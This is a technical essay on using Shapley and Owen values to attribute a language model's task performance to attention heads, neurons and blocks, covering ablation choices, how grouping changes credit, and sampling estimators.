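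A cruder way to remove a whole block is to skip it and pass the stream on unchanged. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* to decide how many weights to delete from each block. They regard coalitions of only a few blocks, such as the first and last of eight, as meaningless, because the later block receives input unlike any it received in training. So they vary only a window of neighbouring blocks and leave the rest intact, which cuts the coalitions for a 32-block model from about 4.3 billion to 512. Their concern is reasonable, but the results are no longer Shapley values and may not add up to the full score. The method also misses redundancy between blocks too far apart to fall in the same window.

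A milder alternative is to degrade absent players instead of removing them. *All for 1-Bit* (2026) compresses the blocks outside the coalition but keeps them in the network. The values then measure what a block loses when compressed, which is useful for planning compression but not for finding out what the block does.

### Making the levels add up

Whatever the replacement, ablating a group must produce the same network as ablating all its members. If the researcher uses a different ablation method to score whole blocks, the blocks and their members are scored in different games, and the members' Owen values no longer add up to the block's value.

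A researcher can easily break this rule by accident, for example by skipping blocks at the upper level and using mean ablation for heads and neurons at the lower one. A skipped block adds nothing to the residual stream, but a block whose heads and neurons are all mean-ablated still adds its average output. Zero ablation comes closer to skipping the block, but it leaves in place the fixed bias vector that GPT-2 adds to the output of each sublayer. The researcher can fix this by leaving the biases intact at every level or by making them separate players.

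Mean ablation is consistent if all the averages come from the same intact runs. A sublayer's output is the sum of its heads' or neurons' outputs plus the bias, so its average is the sum of their averages plus the bias. Replacing the whole residual stream after a block with its average is a mistake, because that also erases everything earlier blocks added.

If resampling replaces a group's output with its output on another prompt, all the group's members have to take their replacement values from that same prompt. Drawing a separate prompt for each head would combine outputs that never occur together, so the sublayer's output would differ from its output on any real prompt. The simplest solution is to draw one replacement prompt for all the ablated components in a run, use the same set of draws for every coalition, and average the scores over the draws.

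### Choosing the score and the prompts

A language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit and converts the logits into probabilities. The usual score for indirect object identification is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. At that difference, the right name is about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

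How well the model appears to do on the same prompts depends on the score. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave it an average probability of only 49%, since many words other than names can follow "gave a drink to". A component that raises both names' logits equally gets no credit under the logit difference, but it gets credit under the probability for making the model more likely to output a name at all.

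Accuracy misses changes in the logit difference that don't cross zero. Suppose the logit difference is −1 with two heads ablated and each head adds 2, so it is 1 with one head intact and 3 with both. The heads contribute independently to the logit difference, and each gets a credit of 2 however they are grouped. If the score is accuracy instead, the same heads are redundant, because either one is enough to get the answer right and the second adds nothing. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) used prompts on which GPT-2 small always gives the right name the higher logit, with an average logit difference of 3.73. An ablation could remove most of that difference on every prompt without affecting the accuracy.

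Studies also define accuracy differently. *Certified Circuits* (2026) counts an answer as correct only if the right name scores higher than every other token, a harder test than outscoring one other name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small on its own set of prompts for the task, about 20 points below Wang and colleagues' figure. Values from two studies of the same task may therefore not be comparable.

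Sun and colleagues measure general language ability with inverse perplexity, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the actual next tokens. It is 1 for a perfect model and close to 0 for a useless one. Its disadvantage is that a block's value doesn't split into values for the individual texts, because inverse perplexity isn't an average over texts. The average log-probability contains the same information and does split this way.

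Some scores limit in advance which kinds of interaction an analysis can find. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) scores a set of heads by the joint entropy of the tokens they attend to most, which measures how varied the combinations of those tokens are. The joint entropy of two heads can't exceed the sum of their separate entropies, so every pair is redundant or independent under this score, regardless of how the heads affect the model's answer.

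### A worked example with ten heads

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) made all these choices in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, for a game small enough to compute in full. Their players are ten heads of GPT-2 small from five of Wang and colleagues' classes. The score is the logit difference on indirect object identification, averaged over 30 prompts. They replace an ablated head's output with its mean over 30 sentences in which the names are changed so that none repeats. Ten players have 1,024 coalitions, and the researchers ran all of them for each of five random selections of prompts. The experiment took about 21 minutes on one CPU.

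The study was about separating redundancy from synergy, not about Owen values. For each head, it gives the lowest and highest marginal contribution over all coalitions of the other nine, and the contribution when the other nine are all ablated. The paper defines its coalition value as a loss, the negative of the logit difference, but here a positive contribution means that the head helps. The name 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

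| Head | Class | Lowest | Other nine ablated | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.271 | −0.052 | +0.534 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −1.214 | +0.153 | +0.191 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.245 | −0.235 | +0.783 |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | +0.135 | +0.222 | +0.652 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | +0.366 | +0.457 | +1.130 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | +0.320 | +0.467 | +1.815 |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | +0.274 | +0.422 | +1.270 |
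| 5.5 | Induction | +0.222 | +0.369 | +1.508 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | +0.156 | +0.320 | +1.116 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | −0.041 | −0.020 | +0.441 |

Head 10.0 lowers the logit difference by 0.235 when it is the only one of the ten intact, but raises it by 0.783 in the best case. This is likely because a name mover copies whichever name it attends to, and without the S-inhibition heads that may well be the wrong name.

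Head 9.6 is harder to explain. It never adds more than 0.191 and can take away 1.214. Aghilar and colleagues describe it as a backup, but Wang and colleagues list it among the three main name movers, with a strong direct effect in favour of the right name. Both findings can be true because Wang and colleagues isolated what the head writes directly to the output, whereas a marginal contribution also includes how all the later heads respond, including the negative name movers, which lower the logits of the names they attend to.

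The negative name movers aren't among the ten players, and they appear to have stayed intact throughout. Head 9.9 contributes −0.052 when it is the only intact player of the ten, but −0.525 when it is the only intact player in a larger game with 26 heads. If the other 16 heads had been ablated in both games, the two values would be equal. So the choice of players also determines the background against which each player's credit is calculated. In the larger game, the two negative name movers each *raise* the logit difference by more than 1 when restored alone, presumably because they then suppress mostly the wrong name.

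#### Are heads with the same role redundant?

The paper predicted that heads with the same role would be mainly redundant, and both its table captions and its appendix state that the prediction held. The ten-head numbers show the opposite:

| Pairs of heads | Ten heads: synergy | Ten heads: redundancy | 26 heads: synergy | 26 heads: redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
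| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |

Within both roles, synergy exceeds redundancy in the ten-head game, and for the S-inhibition heads it is five times as large as redundancy. The paper's main text calls these heads "mildly synergy-dominated", which contradicts its captions. With 26 heads, redundancy is slightly larger than synergy. The appendix also contains an error. It lists heads 5.5 and 7.3 as the most synergistic pair, with a net value of 0.193, but the four pairs of that type average 0.380, so at least one must be higher.

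Each pair's synergy and redundancy figures are also maxima, the largest values found in any coalition of the other heads. A pair can therefore have a lot of both, and neither number shows how the two heads interact on average, which is what matters for Shapley and Owen values. The prediction about different roles is better supported, since induction and S-inhibition heads are clearly synergistic in both games.

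#### One table for every grouping

Once a researcher has stored the scores of all 1,024 coalitions of the ten heads, they can compute Owen values for any of the 115,975 ways to divide the heads into groups without running the model again. Grouping the heads by role gives five groups, and the formula then uses 352 of the stored scores. Grouping them by layer gives seven groups, and the formula uses 512. Aghilar and colleagues reused their stored scores to check a statistical assumption for all 45 pairs of heads.

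The published ranges limit the Owen values but are not enough to calculate them. An Owen value is an average of marginal contributions, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest. The four S-inhibition heads and heads 5.5 and 3.0 therefore have positive values under every grouping of these ten players. The ranges do not determine whether the values for the three name movers and head 4.11 are positive or negative.

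The 26-head game is too large for this approach. It has about 67 million coalitions, so at the same speed a complete table would take more than two and a half years.

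## How the choice of groups changes each component's share

A complete table of scores lets a researcher try every grouping of ten heads without another model run. The groupings will usually give different answers, though, and anyone who reports one of them should know where the differences come from. The three-head game, in which the task needs C and at least one of A and B, is small enough to show every grouping at once:

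| Grouping | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate, or all in one group (flat) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| AB against C | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| AC against B | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| BC against A | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

All four rows describe the same network, and each row sums to 1. C gets the least credit when A and B share a group, because the pair is then as indispensable as C.

Both zeros occur because a backup earns the point only if it arrives after C and before the other backup, which is impossible when C and the other backup share a group. The backup grouped with C can still earn the point by arriving directly after C.

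### Dividing one interaction term at a time

Under Owen's axioms, each interaction term is split equally among the groups that have components in it, and each group's share is then split equally among those components. This rule explains the whole table. It also follows from the orders of arrival, without any axioms.

Take a game with a single interaction term, where the score is $\lambda_T$ if every member of $T$ is intact and 0 otherwise. The last member of $T$ to arrive earns all of it. Suppose $T$ touches $m_T$ groups and has $t_k$ members in group $G_k$. Since groups arrive as units, each of the $m_T$ groups is equally likely to come last. Inside the last group, each of its $t_k$ members in $T$ is equally likely to complete the set. A member of $G_k$ therefore earns $\lambda_T$ with probability $1/(m_T t_k)$, and its share is

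$$\frac{\lambda_T}{m_T\, t_k}$$

For AC against B, the shares of the three terms add up to the Owen values in the table:

| Interaction term | Size | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, C} | +1 | +1/2 | 0 | +1/2 |
| {B, C} | +1 | 0 | +1/2 | +1/2 |
| {A, B, C} | −1 | −1/4 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| **Owen value** | **1** | **1/4** | **0** | **3/4** |

The flat Shapley value assigns each head 1/3 of the negative three-way term. When A and C share a group, B alone receives half of that term, which cancels the 1/2 that B gets from its interaction with C.

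The same cancellation occurs in the game between groups. He and colleagues note that the interaction term for a set of groups in this game is the sum of all the original terms whose members come from exactly those groups. Both {B, C} and {A, B, C} have members from B's group and the pair's group, so they combine into one term of size 1 − 1 = 0. The only remaining term is {A, C}, which lies entirely inside the pair.

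Regrouping can even change the sign of a component's value. Suppose the two backups interfere slightly with each other, so that the intact network scores 0.8 instead of 1 and the three-way term is −1.2. B's flat value is +0.1, but its Owen value is +0.2 if B shares a group with A and −0.1 if A shares a group with C. A researcher could therefore calculate B's value correctly and report the head as either helpful or harmful, depending on the grouping. This can happen only to a component that helps some coalitions and hurts others, as the three name movers in the ten-head game do.

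### When grouping makes no difference

The flat Shapley value gives each member of $T$ a share of $\lambda_T/|T|$. Subtracting the flat shares from the Owen shares gives the effect of grouping on component $i$ in group $G_k$:

$$\mathrm{Ow}_i - \varphi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \lambda_T \left( \frac{1}{m_T\, t_k} - \frac{1}{|T|} \right)$$

The bracket is 0 when $t_k = |T|/m_T$, which means that $i$'s group has the average number of members in $T$ among groups with at least one member there.

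A term with one member always goes to that member. A term with two members always splits in half, whether the two are in the same group or in different groups. So if the score has no terms with more than two members, every grouping gives the flat Shapley values.

Grouping changes how a term is shared only if the term has at least three members and they are spread unevenly over the groups it touches. If two of three members share a group and the third is in another, the third gets 1/2 of the term instead of 1/3, and the other two get 1/4 each. A four-member term split two and two is still shared equally, but if it is split three and one, the member on its own gets 1/2 and the others get 1/6 each.

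Grouping can change how each term of the score is shared without changing any head's total credit, because the changes can cancel. Suppose four heads form two pairs, AB and CD, and every complete trio adds 1 to the score. Any three heads score 1, and all four score 4, because they contain four trios. Each trio has two heads from one pair and one from the other. Grouping raises the single head's share of that trio's point from 1/3 to 1/2 and lowers the other two heads' shares from 1/3 to 1/4 each. Each head is the single one in one trio and half of a pair in two others, so its credit is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, the same as its flat value. Getting the same credits from two groupings therefore doesn't prove that the score has no large interactions.

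#### Looking for larger interactions

Calculating every interaction term takes a complete table of scores, but a result in *Conditional Co-Ablation* suggests a check that needs fewer scores. Ablating a set of heads may change how much damage ablating another head does. The paper proves that this change equals the sum of all the interactions that include that head and at least one member of the set. For three name movers and one possible backup, the sum contains three pairs, three trios and one set of four.

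A researcher can measure the three pairs separately by ablating one name mover at a time, with and without the possible backup. If the pairs don't account for the whole change, the remainder must come from larger interactions. A remainder of 0 is weaker evidence that there are no larger interactions, since they can cancel here too. This method takes 10 ablation settings instead of 16 for three name movers, and 24 instead of 2,048 for ten. The paper counts interactions among ablated heads rather than intact ones, but the largest interaction is the same size either way.

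The experiments in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* probably include a three-way interaction between neurons. The paper studied how four chat models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict, and later neurons, which the paper calls counterweights, opposed their effect.

Llama-3-8B has a single core neuron. Any interaction between it and one counterweight involves only those two, so no grouping can change how they share it. The other three models have two core neurons each. At some disturbance strengths, disturbing both core neurons together moved some later neurons by more than the sum of the effects of disturbing each alone. That excess involves at least three neurons.

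In Gemma-2-9B, the two core neurons are in layers 28 and 33, and the paper's main example of a counterweight is in layer 38. Grouping by layer would put each of the three in a separate group, so each would keep a 1/3 share of a three-way term among them. A functional grouping that puts the two core neurons together would raise the counterweight's share to 1/2. The experiment replaced activations with blends of their values on two matched prompts, so zero ablation might produce a different interaction.

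### Group size

Uneven groups have their largest effect when many components all depend on one another. Suppose a task needs all five of a set of heads, so that the score has a single interaction term with five members. The flat Shapley value of each head is 0.2. The Owen values depend only on the sizes of the groups:

| Group sizes | Share of each head |
|---|---|
| 5, or 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 0.2 for all |
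| 4 + 1 | 0.125 for the four, 0.5 for the one alone |
| 3 + 2 | 1/6 for the three, 1/4 for the two |
| 3 + 1 + 1 | 1/9 for the three, 1/3 for those alone |
| 2 + 2 + 1 | 1/6 for the four in pairs, 1/3 for the one alone |
| 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 0.125 for the two, 1/4 for those alone |

The five heads affect the score identically, yet a head's share can range from 1/9 to 1/2 depending on the grouping. A head's share can change even when its own group stays the same. If four heads form one group and the fifth is alone, the fifth gets 1/2. If the researcher splits the four into two pairs, the fifth head's share drops to 1/3.

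Economists have long known about this effect from studying players who are deciding whether to team up. In a vote that needs all $n$ players, $k$ players who merge get $1/(n-k+1)$ between them, according to *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009). Four players out of five would get 1/2 together, compared with 4/5 if they stayed separate. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga (2008), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Three Values in Games with Coalition Structure*, call this the Harsanyi paradox and attribute it to the Owen value treating groups equally regardless of size.

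Merging components into a group can raise their total credit as well as lower it. When A and B form a group in the three-head game, their total rises from 1/3 to 1/2 because the three-way term is negative and they take a smaller share of it.

#### Weighting groups by size

One remedy is to give each group a weight equal to its number of members. The four heads in the 4 + 1 grouping then get 4/5 together, and every head gets 0.2 again. Vidal-Puga (2012), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, justifies such weights by letting players keep their "right to talk" when they join a group. According to his abstract, the paradox then disappears for convex games, in which a player's marginal contribution never shrinks as the coalition grows. The game for a network with backup heads is not convex, because a backup adds less when the original head is intact.

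Weighting groups by size causes a bigger problem in a transformer. A block of GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads and 3,072 MLP neurons. If a task needs both the attention and MLP sublayers, weighting by size gives the MLP sublayer 3,072/3,084 of the credit, or 99.6%, even if only one of its neurons does anything. The Owen value gives each sublayer half the credit and gives none to the neurons that do nothing.

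Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga mention a case where size is the right weight. If a group is useless unless all its members are present, its weighted share equals the sum of its members' flat Shapley values. An MLP sublayer with thousands of neurons hardly meets that condition.

#### Five backups give the same numbers

Now suppose any one of the five heads is enough, so that each is a backup for the other four. The first head in the order now earns the point, instead of the last. Reversing an order that keeps every group together gives another such order, so each head is as likely to come first as last, and the table above still applies.

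Neither the flat Shapley value nor the Owen value distinguishes a task that needs all five heads from one where any one of them is enough. A head can have a credit of 0.125 in either case. Ablating one head from the intact network separates the two cases. The score drops to 0 if the task needs all five heads and stays the same if any one is enough.

### Grouping by block, by sublayer or by function

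The rows of the three-head table correspond to choices that researchers face with real models. Suppose A is a head in block 1, C is an MLP neuron in block 1, and B is a head in block 2. Grouping by block puts A with C and gives B a credit of 0. Grouping by sublayer separates all three, so B gets its flat value of 1/6. Grouping by function puts the two backups, A and B, together and gives B 1/4.

#### By block

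This grouping suits decisions about whole blocks, such as which to remove to make a model smaller. It treats each of the other blocks as either fully intact or fully ablated. B's value of 0 correctly reflects that block 2 can be removed as long as block 1 stays whole. That value would mislead someone who wants to trim parts of several blocks, because removing both A and block 2 breaks the task.

#### By sublayer

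Grouping components into attention and MLPs is used to measure how much a behaviour depends on each. This grouping assumes that the two groups should count as equals, however many components each contains.

Suppose a task needs one head and 100 neurons from the MLP sublayer of the same block. The flat Shapley value gives 1/101 to each component, so the MLP sublayer gets 99% of the credit just because it is built from smaller pieces. Grouping by sublayer gives 1/2 to the head and 1/200 to each neuron. Grouping by block, without dividing the block into sublayers, puts all 101 components in one group, so the head gets 1/101 again. For comparing attention with MLPs, an equal split between the sublayers seems much more sensible to me than a split by number of components, but it is still an assumption.

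#### By function

A functional grouping shows how much each step of a known mechanism contributes, so the researcher must already know the steps. Its great advantage is that it can put backup components in the same group wherever they are in the network.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the three main name movers from GPT-2 small's indirect object identification circuit changes the original logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. If the two classes are separate groups, they can substitute for each other, as A and B do in the flat version of the three-head game. An indispensable class elsewhere in the circuit would then receive extra credit, just as C gets 2/3 when A and B are separate and 1/2 when they are grouped together.

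There is good evidence that these backups belong with the name movers in particular. Removing the name movers identified the known backups with a score of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. The paper also found 16 other sets of three heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage, but removing those sets identified the backups no better than chance, with an average score of 0.40.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* supports a different label for some of these heads. Its method could be applied to ten heads in the circuit. Seven of them responded in proportion to the name movers' signal, and all seven were counterweights. A researcher could still group them with the name movers, but the group's total would be the name movers' support minus the counterweights' opposition, which could be small even if both were large.

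### Why a group's value differs from the sum of its members' flat values

The sharing rule also gives the exact difference between a group's own Shapley value in the game between groups, $\Phi_k$, and the sum of its members' flat values:

$$\Phi_k - \sum_{i \in G_k} \varphi_i = \sum_{T:\, t_k > 0} \lambda_T \left( \frac{1}{m_T} - \frac{t_k}{|T|} \right)$$

In the game between groups, $G_k$ shares the term for $T$ equally with the other groups that have members in $T$, while the flat values give it a share in proportion to its number of members in $T$. For A and B in the three-head game, only the three-way term contributes to the difference between the pair's value of 1/2 and the flat total of 1/3, which is −1 × (1/2 − 2/3) = 1/6.

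*Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) proves that the two totals agree for the input features of a prediction model if the groups of features are statistically independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. No interaction then crosses from one group to another. The formula shows that this requirement is stronger than necessary, since interactions between two components in different groups don't make the totals differ. The blocks of a transformer can't be expected to meet it, because later blocks take the output of earlier ones as their input.

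#### Conflicts between words and phrases

Zheng, Deng and Zhang study the same mismatch for a model's inputs in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (ICML 2025). Explaining a model's response to "raining cats and dogs" requires deciding whether the players are word fragments, words or the whole phrase. The paper argues that no division is universally accepted and that conflicts between the resulting values are unavoidable.

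It describes the model's output with two kinds of interaction. An AND interaction, like the interaction terms used so far, appears only when every member of a set is present. An OR interaction appears when at least one member is present. For example, either "boring" or "disappointing" may be enough to mark a film review as negative. The flat Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its members.

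Zheng and colleagues define a value for a group $S$ that differs from its Shapley value in the game between groups. The group gets a share $|S|/|T|$ of every interaction $T$ that contains all of $S$, and nothing from interactions that contain only some of its members. This group value differs from the sum of the members' flat values only by the members' shares of those partial interactions.

This definition has a weakness when applied to backup heads. With AND interactions alone, the only term in the three-head game that contains both A and B is {A, B, C}, at −1. The pair's value is therefore −2/3, although the task fails without the pair. But the same scores can be described with OR interactions, with +1 for C, +1 for "A or B" and −1 for "A, B or C". The pair's value is then 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, which no longer conflicts with the flat values.

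The paper chooses the description with the smallest total size of interactions, but here both totals are 3, so this rule can't decide between them. The Owen value doesn't require choosing a description, because it depends only on the scores and the grouping.

The paper's more practical contribution is a measure of whether a group is a natural unit. It is the fraction of the group's total interaction strength, ignoring signs, that comes from interactions containing the whole group. In a film review, the phrase "mesmerizing performances" scored 0.743 on the language model BERT-large and 0.746 on LLaMA. The words "rivaling blair", which split the film title "Blair Witch", scored 0.425 on BERT-large. These are only two phrases, but the measure also averaged 0.948 for good groups and 0.013 for bad ones in networks trained on functions with known interactions.

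A researcher with a complete table of scores could use the same measure to screen groups of heads. The result again depends on the choice of description. The pair A and B scores 0.4 with AND interactions and 1, the maximum, with OR interactions. Large groups will tend to score low because few interactions are likely to include every member.

### The objection that groups are arbitrary

The same head can get 1/9 or 1/2 depending on how the components are grouped, so it is reasonable to ask why anyone should believe either number. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) develops this objection for markets in training data, where each seller contributes a group of data points and is paid according to the group's Shapley value. A seller can often earn more by splitting its data among several subsidiaries, which the paper calls a shell company attack. Other sellers lose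 money even though their own data hasn't changed.

Lee and colleagues prove that splitting a group raises its expected total if a certain third difference of the learning curve is positive. Let $g(s)$ be the expected gain in performance from adding one more random data point to a training set of $s$. The condition is

$$g(s+2) - 2g(s+1) + g(s) > 0$$

The left side is the average interaction among three data points when $s$ others are already present. This fits the sharing rule, in which grouping can affect only three-way and larger terms.

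The paper solves this with an axiom called faithfulness, which requires that a group's value not depend on how the players outside it are grouped. The only rule that satisfies both this axiom and group versions of Shapley's four axioms is to add up the members' flat Shapley values. The Owen value violates faithfulness, since the fifth head's credit fell from 1/2 to 1/3 when the other heads were grouped differently. With the Owen value, a researcher can make a favourite head look important by giving it a group of its own and putting all its partners in another.

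The theorem is correct, but it takes the individual players as given, which is natural for data points and much less so for networks. Suppose a task needs two heads, X and Y, so each has a flat Shapley value of 1/2. If the researcher counts X as two halves and the task needs both, there are three players with 1/3 each, and X's total rises to 2/3. The same objection therefore applies to the flat Shapley value, since it depends on how the researcher divides the network into players. Treating the two halves of X as a group brings X's total back to 1/2.

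Chen and colleagues show the same thing with a credit scoring example that doesn't add any players. A model predicts default from the number of payments less than three months overdue, the number more than three months overdue, and income. One applicant has 0 of the first, 40 of the second, and an income of 20. Either the 40 late payments or the income alone brings the prediction close to 1, so each gets about 1/2, and the two payment features together get about 1/2.

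A bank could record the same facts as 40 late payments in total, 40 of them more than three months overdue. Any one of three numbers is then enough, so each gets about 1/3 and the payment features total 2/3. The flat total has changed even though the applicant and the predictions are the same. In the game between groups, payment history gets 1/2 under both ways of recording it.

A researcher can mix the 64 output channels of an attention head without changing what the head does. If the channels are separate players with no groups, the head's total credit can depend on how they are mixed, but grouping the channels of each head prevents this.

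Efficiency is not a reason to prefer the flat value either. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes a family of rules that divide each interaction term among its members using non-negative weights that sum to 1, and every rule in the family distributes the full score. The family includes both the flat Shapley value, with weights $1/|T|$, and the Owen value, with weights $1/(m_T t_k)$. Weighting individual components equally is the right choice only if they are the right units to treat equally.

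Some groupings are still better than others. A model's division into heads, sublayers and blocks is fixed before anyone measures a score, so a researcher can't adjust it to favour a particular head. Researchers have more freedom to adjust functional groups, particularly if they use the same prompts to define the groups and compute the credit. The flat values are worth reporting alongside the grouped values for either kind of grouping, since a large gap between the two can come only from interactions among three or more components.

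## Estimating Owen values by sampling

Grouping makes exact values much cheaper to compute, but not cheap enough for a whole model. With the 144 heads of GPT-2 small as players, the flat Shapley value needs the scores of all 2¹⁴⁴ coalitions. The Owen value needs only coalitions that consist of whole groups plus, at most, part of one more. If the 12 heads of each block form a group, there are 2¹² coalitions of whole groups. Each of the others has one partly intact block (12 choices), some but not all of that block's heads (2¹² − 2 choices), and any selection of the other 11 blocks (2¹¹ choices). The total is

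$$12 \times 2^{11} \times (2^{12} - 2) + 2^{12} = 100{,}618{,}240$$

Mei and Lin give the general formula and note that balanced hierarchies reduce the number of scores the most. Dividing 144 heads into 12 groups of 12 requires fewer scores than any other division into equal groups. Nine groups of 16 would need about 151 million scores, and 16 groups of nine about 267 million.

Even 100 million would take almost four years on one CPU at the speed of Aghilar and colleagues' ten-head experiment. Exact calculation is impossible in practice for neurons, because the neurons in a single MLP sublayer of GPT-2 small have 2³⁰⁷² subsets. Researchers therefore estimate the values from a random sample of orders.

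### Sampling nested orders

The simplest method follows directly from the definition of the Owen value:

1. Shuffle the 12 blocks.
2. Shuffle the 12 heads inside each block.
3. Ablate all 144 heads and record the score.
4. Restore the heads one at a time in the shuffled order, record the score after each, and credit each head with the change.
5. Repeat with new shuffles, then average each head's credits.

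Each order requires scoring 145 coalitions, including the empty one. The credits in each order sum to exactly $v(N)$, so their averages do too, even after only a few orders. *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009) presents a sampling method for the flat value, and Saavedra-Nieves, García-Jurado and Fiestras-Janeiro (2018) adapted this kind of method to the Owen value in *Estimation of the Owen Value Based on Sampling*.

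In *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling*, Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) instead draw a separate coalition for each player. They pick a random set of other groups, then a random set of other members of the player's group, and measure the score with and without the player. That takes two scores per head, or 288 to give every head one marginal contribution, about twice as many as with a nested order.

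### How many orders are enough

The standard error of a head's estimate is the standard deviation of its marginal contributions divided by the square root of the number of orders. If the standard deviation is 0.5, 400 orders give a standard error of 0.5/20 = 0.025. Each order requires 145 scores, so 400 orders require 400 × 145 = 58,000. Each score is an average over prompts, so with 100 prompts the estimate takes 5.8 million runs of the model.

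If ablating every head reduced the average logit difference of 3.56 on indirect object identification to zero, the average head's credit would be 3.56/144, or about 0.025, the same size as the standard error. This many sampled orders is therefore enough to identify heads with credits of a few tenths, but not to rank the ordinary heads. Halving the standard error takes four times as many orders.

The 0.5 is an assumption, and a researcher should replace it with the standard deviations from a pilot of perhaps 30 orders. It is probably an overestimate for most heads. A standard deviation can't exceed half the range of the values, and in the ten-head game that limit was between 0.24 and 0.75, even though those heads were chosen for their importance to the task.

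With this budget, a 95% confidence interval for one head's Owen value is about ±0.05. Among 144 heads, about seven of these intervals will miss the true value. For all 144 intervals to contain their true values with 95% probability, each must be about ±0.09.

Saavedra-Nieves and colleagues also provide results for choosing a sample size that guarantees a given error bound. Such guarantees can be expensive. A standard one, Hoeffding's inequality, uses only the range $w$ of the marginal contributions. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\alpha$, it requires

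$$K \ge \frac{w^2 \ln(2/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

orders. For a range of 2, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, $K$ is about 2,950. The normal approximation with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives 384.

The Mixtral run by Dixit and colleagues took nine days to compute about 257,000 scores, or roughly three seconds each. At that speed, 58,000 scores would take two days. Researchers can also take several measurements from the same runs. For example, Dixit and colleagues recorded whole images from a face generator and obtained a separate Shapley value for each filter's effect on every pixel.

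#### Exact totals for the blocks

Computing the 12 blocks' totals exactly takes only 4,096 scores, so a researcher can do that and use sampling only to divide each total among the block's heads. The sampled values for a block's heads will usually add up to slightly more or less than its exact total. Dividing the difference equally among the 12 heads corrects this without biasing the estimates, but a head that does nothing may then get a small nonzero credit.

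#### Fewer prompts, more orders

In the setting Kotsiopoulos and colleagues study, the players are input features, and absent features take their values from other data points. Instead of averaging every score over a whole dataset, they draw one new data point with each coalition. This makes the number of model runs proportional to $K$, rather than the $K^2$ needed to average $K$ coalitions over $K$ data points, and the error still falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$.

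For attention heads, a researcher can likewise draw one prompt for each order, plus one replacement prompt if the ablation uses resampling, and keep them fixed until the order is finished. Changing the prompt partway through would mix differences between prompts into the heads' credits.

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 between orders and 1 between prompts within an order. With 100 new prompts for each of 400 orders, the variance of the estimate is 0.25/400 + 1/40,000 = 0.00065. With $K$ orders and one new prompt for each, the variance is 1.25/$K$, so about 1,920 orders give the same precision. That takes roughly 280,000 runs instead of 5.8 million. The reduction in computing time is proportionally smaller, because graphics processors can run many prompts together efficiently. Using one prompt per order also requires a score that is an average over prompts, which rules out inverse perplexity.

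### Sampling one group at a time

A researcher who cares about only one block can avoid restoring the other 132 heads one by one:

1. Draw a number $t$ at random between 0 and 1.
2. Leave each other block intact with probability $t$, and otherwise ablate all its heads.
3. Ablate the 12 heads of the chosen block and record the score.
4. Restore those heads one at a time in random order, recording each change.

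Each draw requires 13 scores, so 400 draws require 5,200 instead of 58,000. Doing this for all 12 blocks would require 156 scores per round, slightly more than a nested order requires.

To see why the method gives Owen's weights, imagine that every block arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. If the chosen block arrives at time $t$, each of the others has arrived earlier with probability $t$, independently of the rest. Sorting the arrival times gives every order of the blocks the same probability, just as shuffling does. In symbols, the probability that a particular set $R$ of the other groups is intact is

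$$\int_0^1 t^{|R|}(1-t)^{m-1-|R|}\,dt = \frac{|R|!\,(m-|R|-1)!}{m!}$$

which is the first weight in the double sum. The random order of the heads inside the block supplies the second.

This also works for a single neuron. The researcher draws one number for the other blocks, another for the attention sublayer of the neuron's own block, and a third for the other neurons in its MLP sublayer. Computing the neuron's marginal contribution then requires two scores, whereas restoring the whole sublayer neuron by neuron requires 3,073.

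*A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) uses the name "Owen sampling" for a method that estimates Shapley values, not Owen values. The name comes from Owen's integral formula for the Shapley value. The method has no groups and includes each player with probability $t$, which steps through 0, 1/Q, 2/Q and so on up to 1. As printed, the algorithm adds up results from $Q + 1$ values of $t$ but divides by $Q$, so with $Q = 10$ a player that always adds 1 would get 1.1. Giving the two end values half weight corrects this.

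### Savings that carry over from the flat value

#### Reversed orders

Many samplers pair each order with its reverse. The reverse of a nested order is also nested, so this works unchanged for the Owen value. *Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) proved that one order and its reverse give the exact flat values if no interaction involves more than two players. Whichever member of a two-way interaction arrives second is credited with the whole term. Reversing the order makes the other member second, so each averages half.

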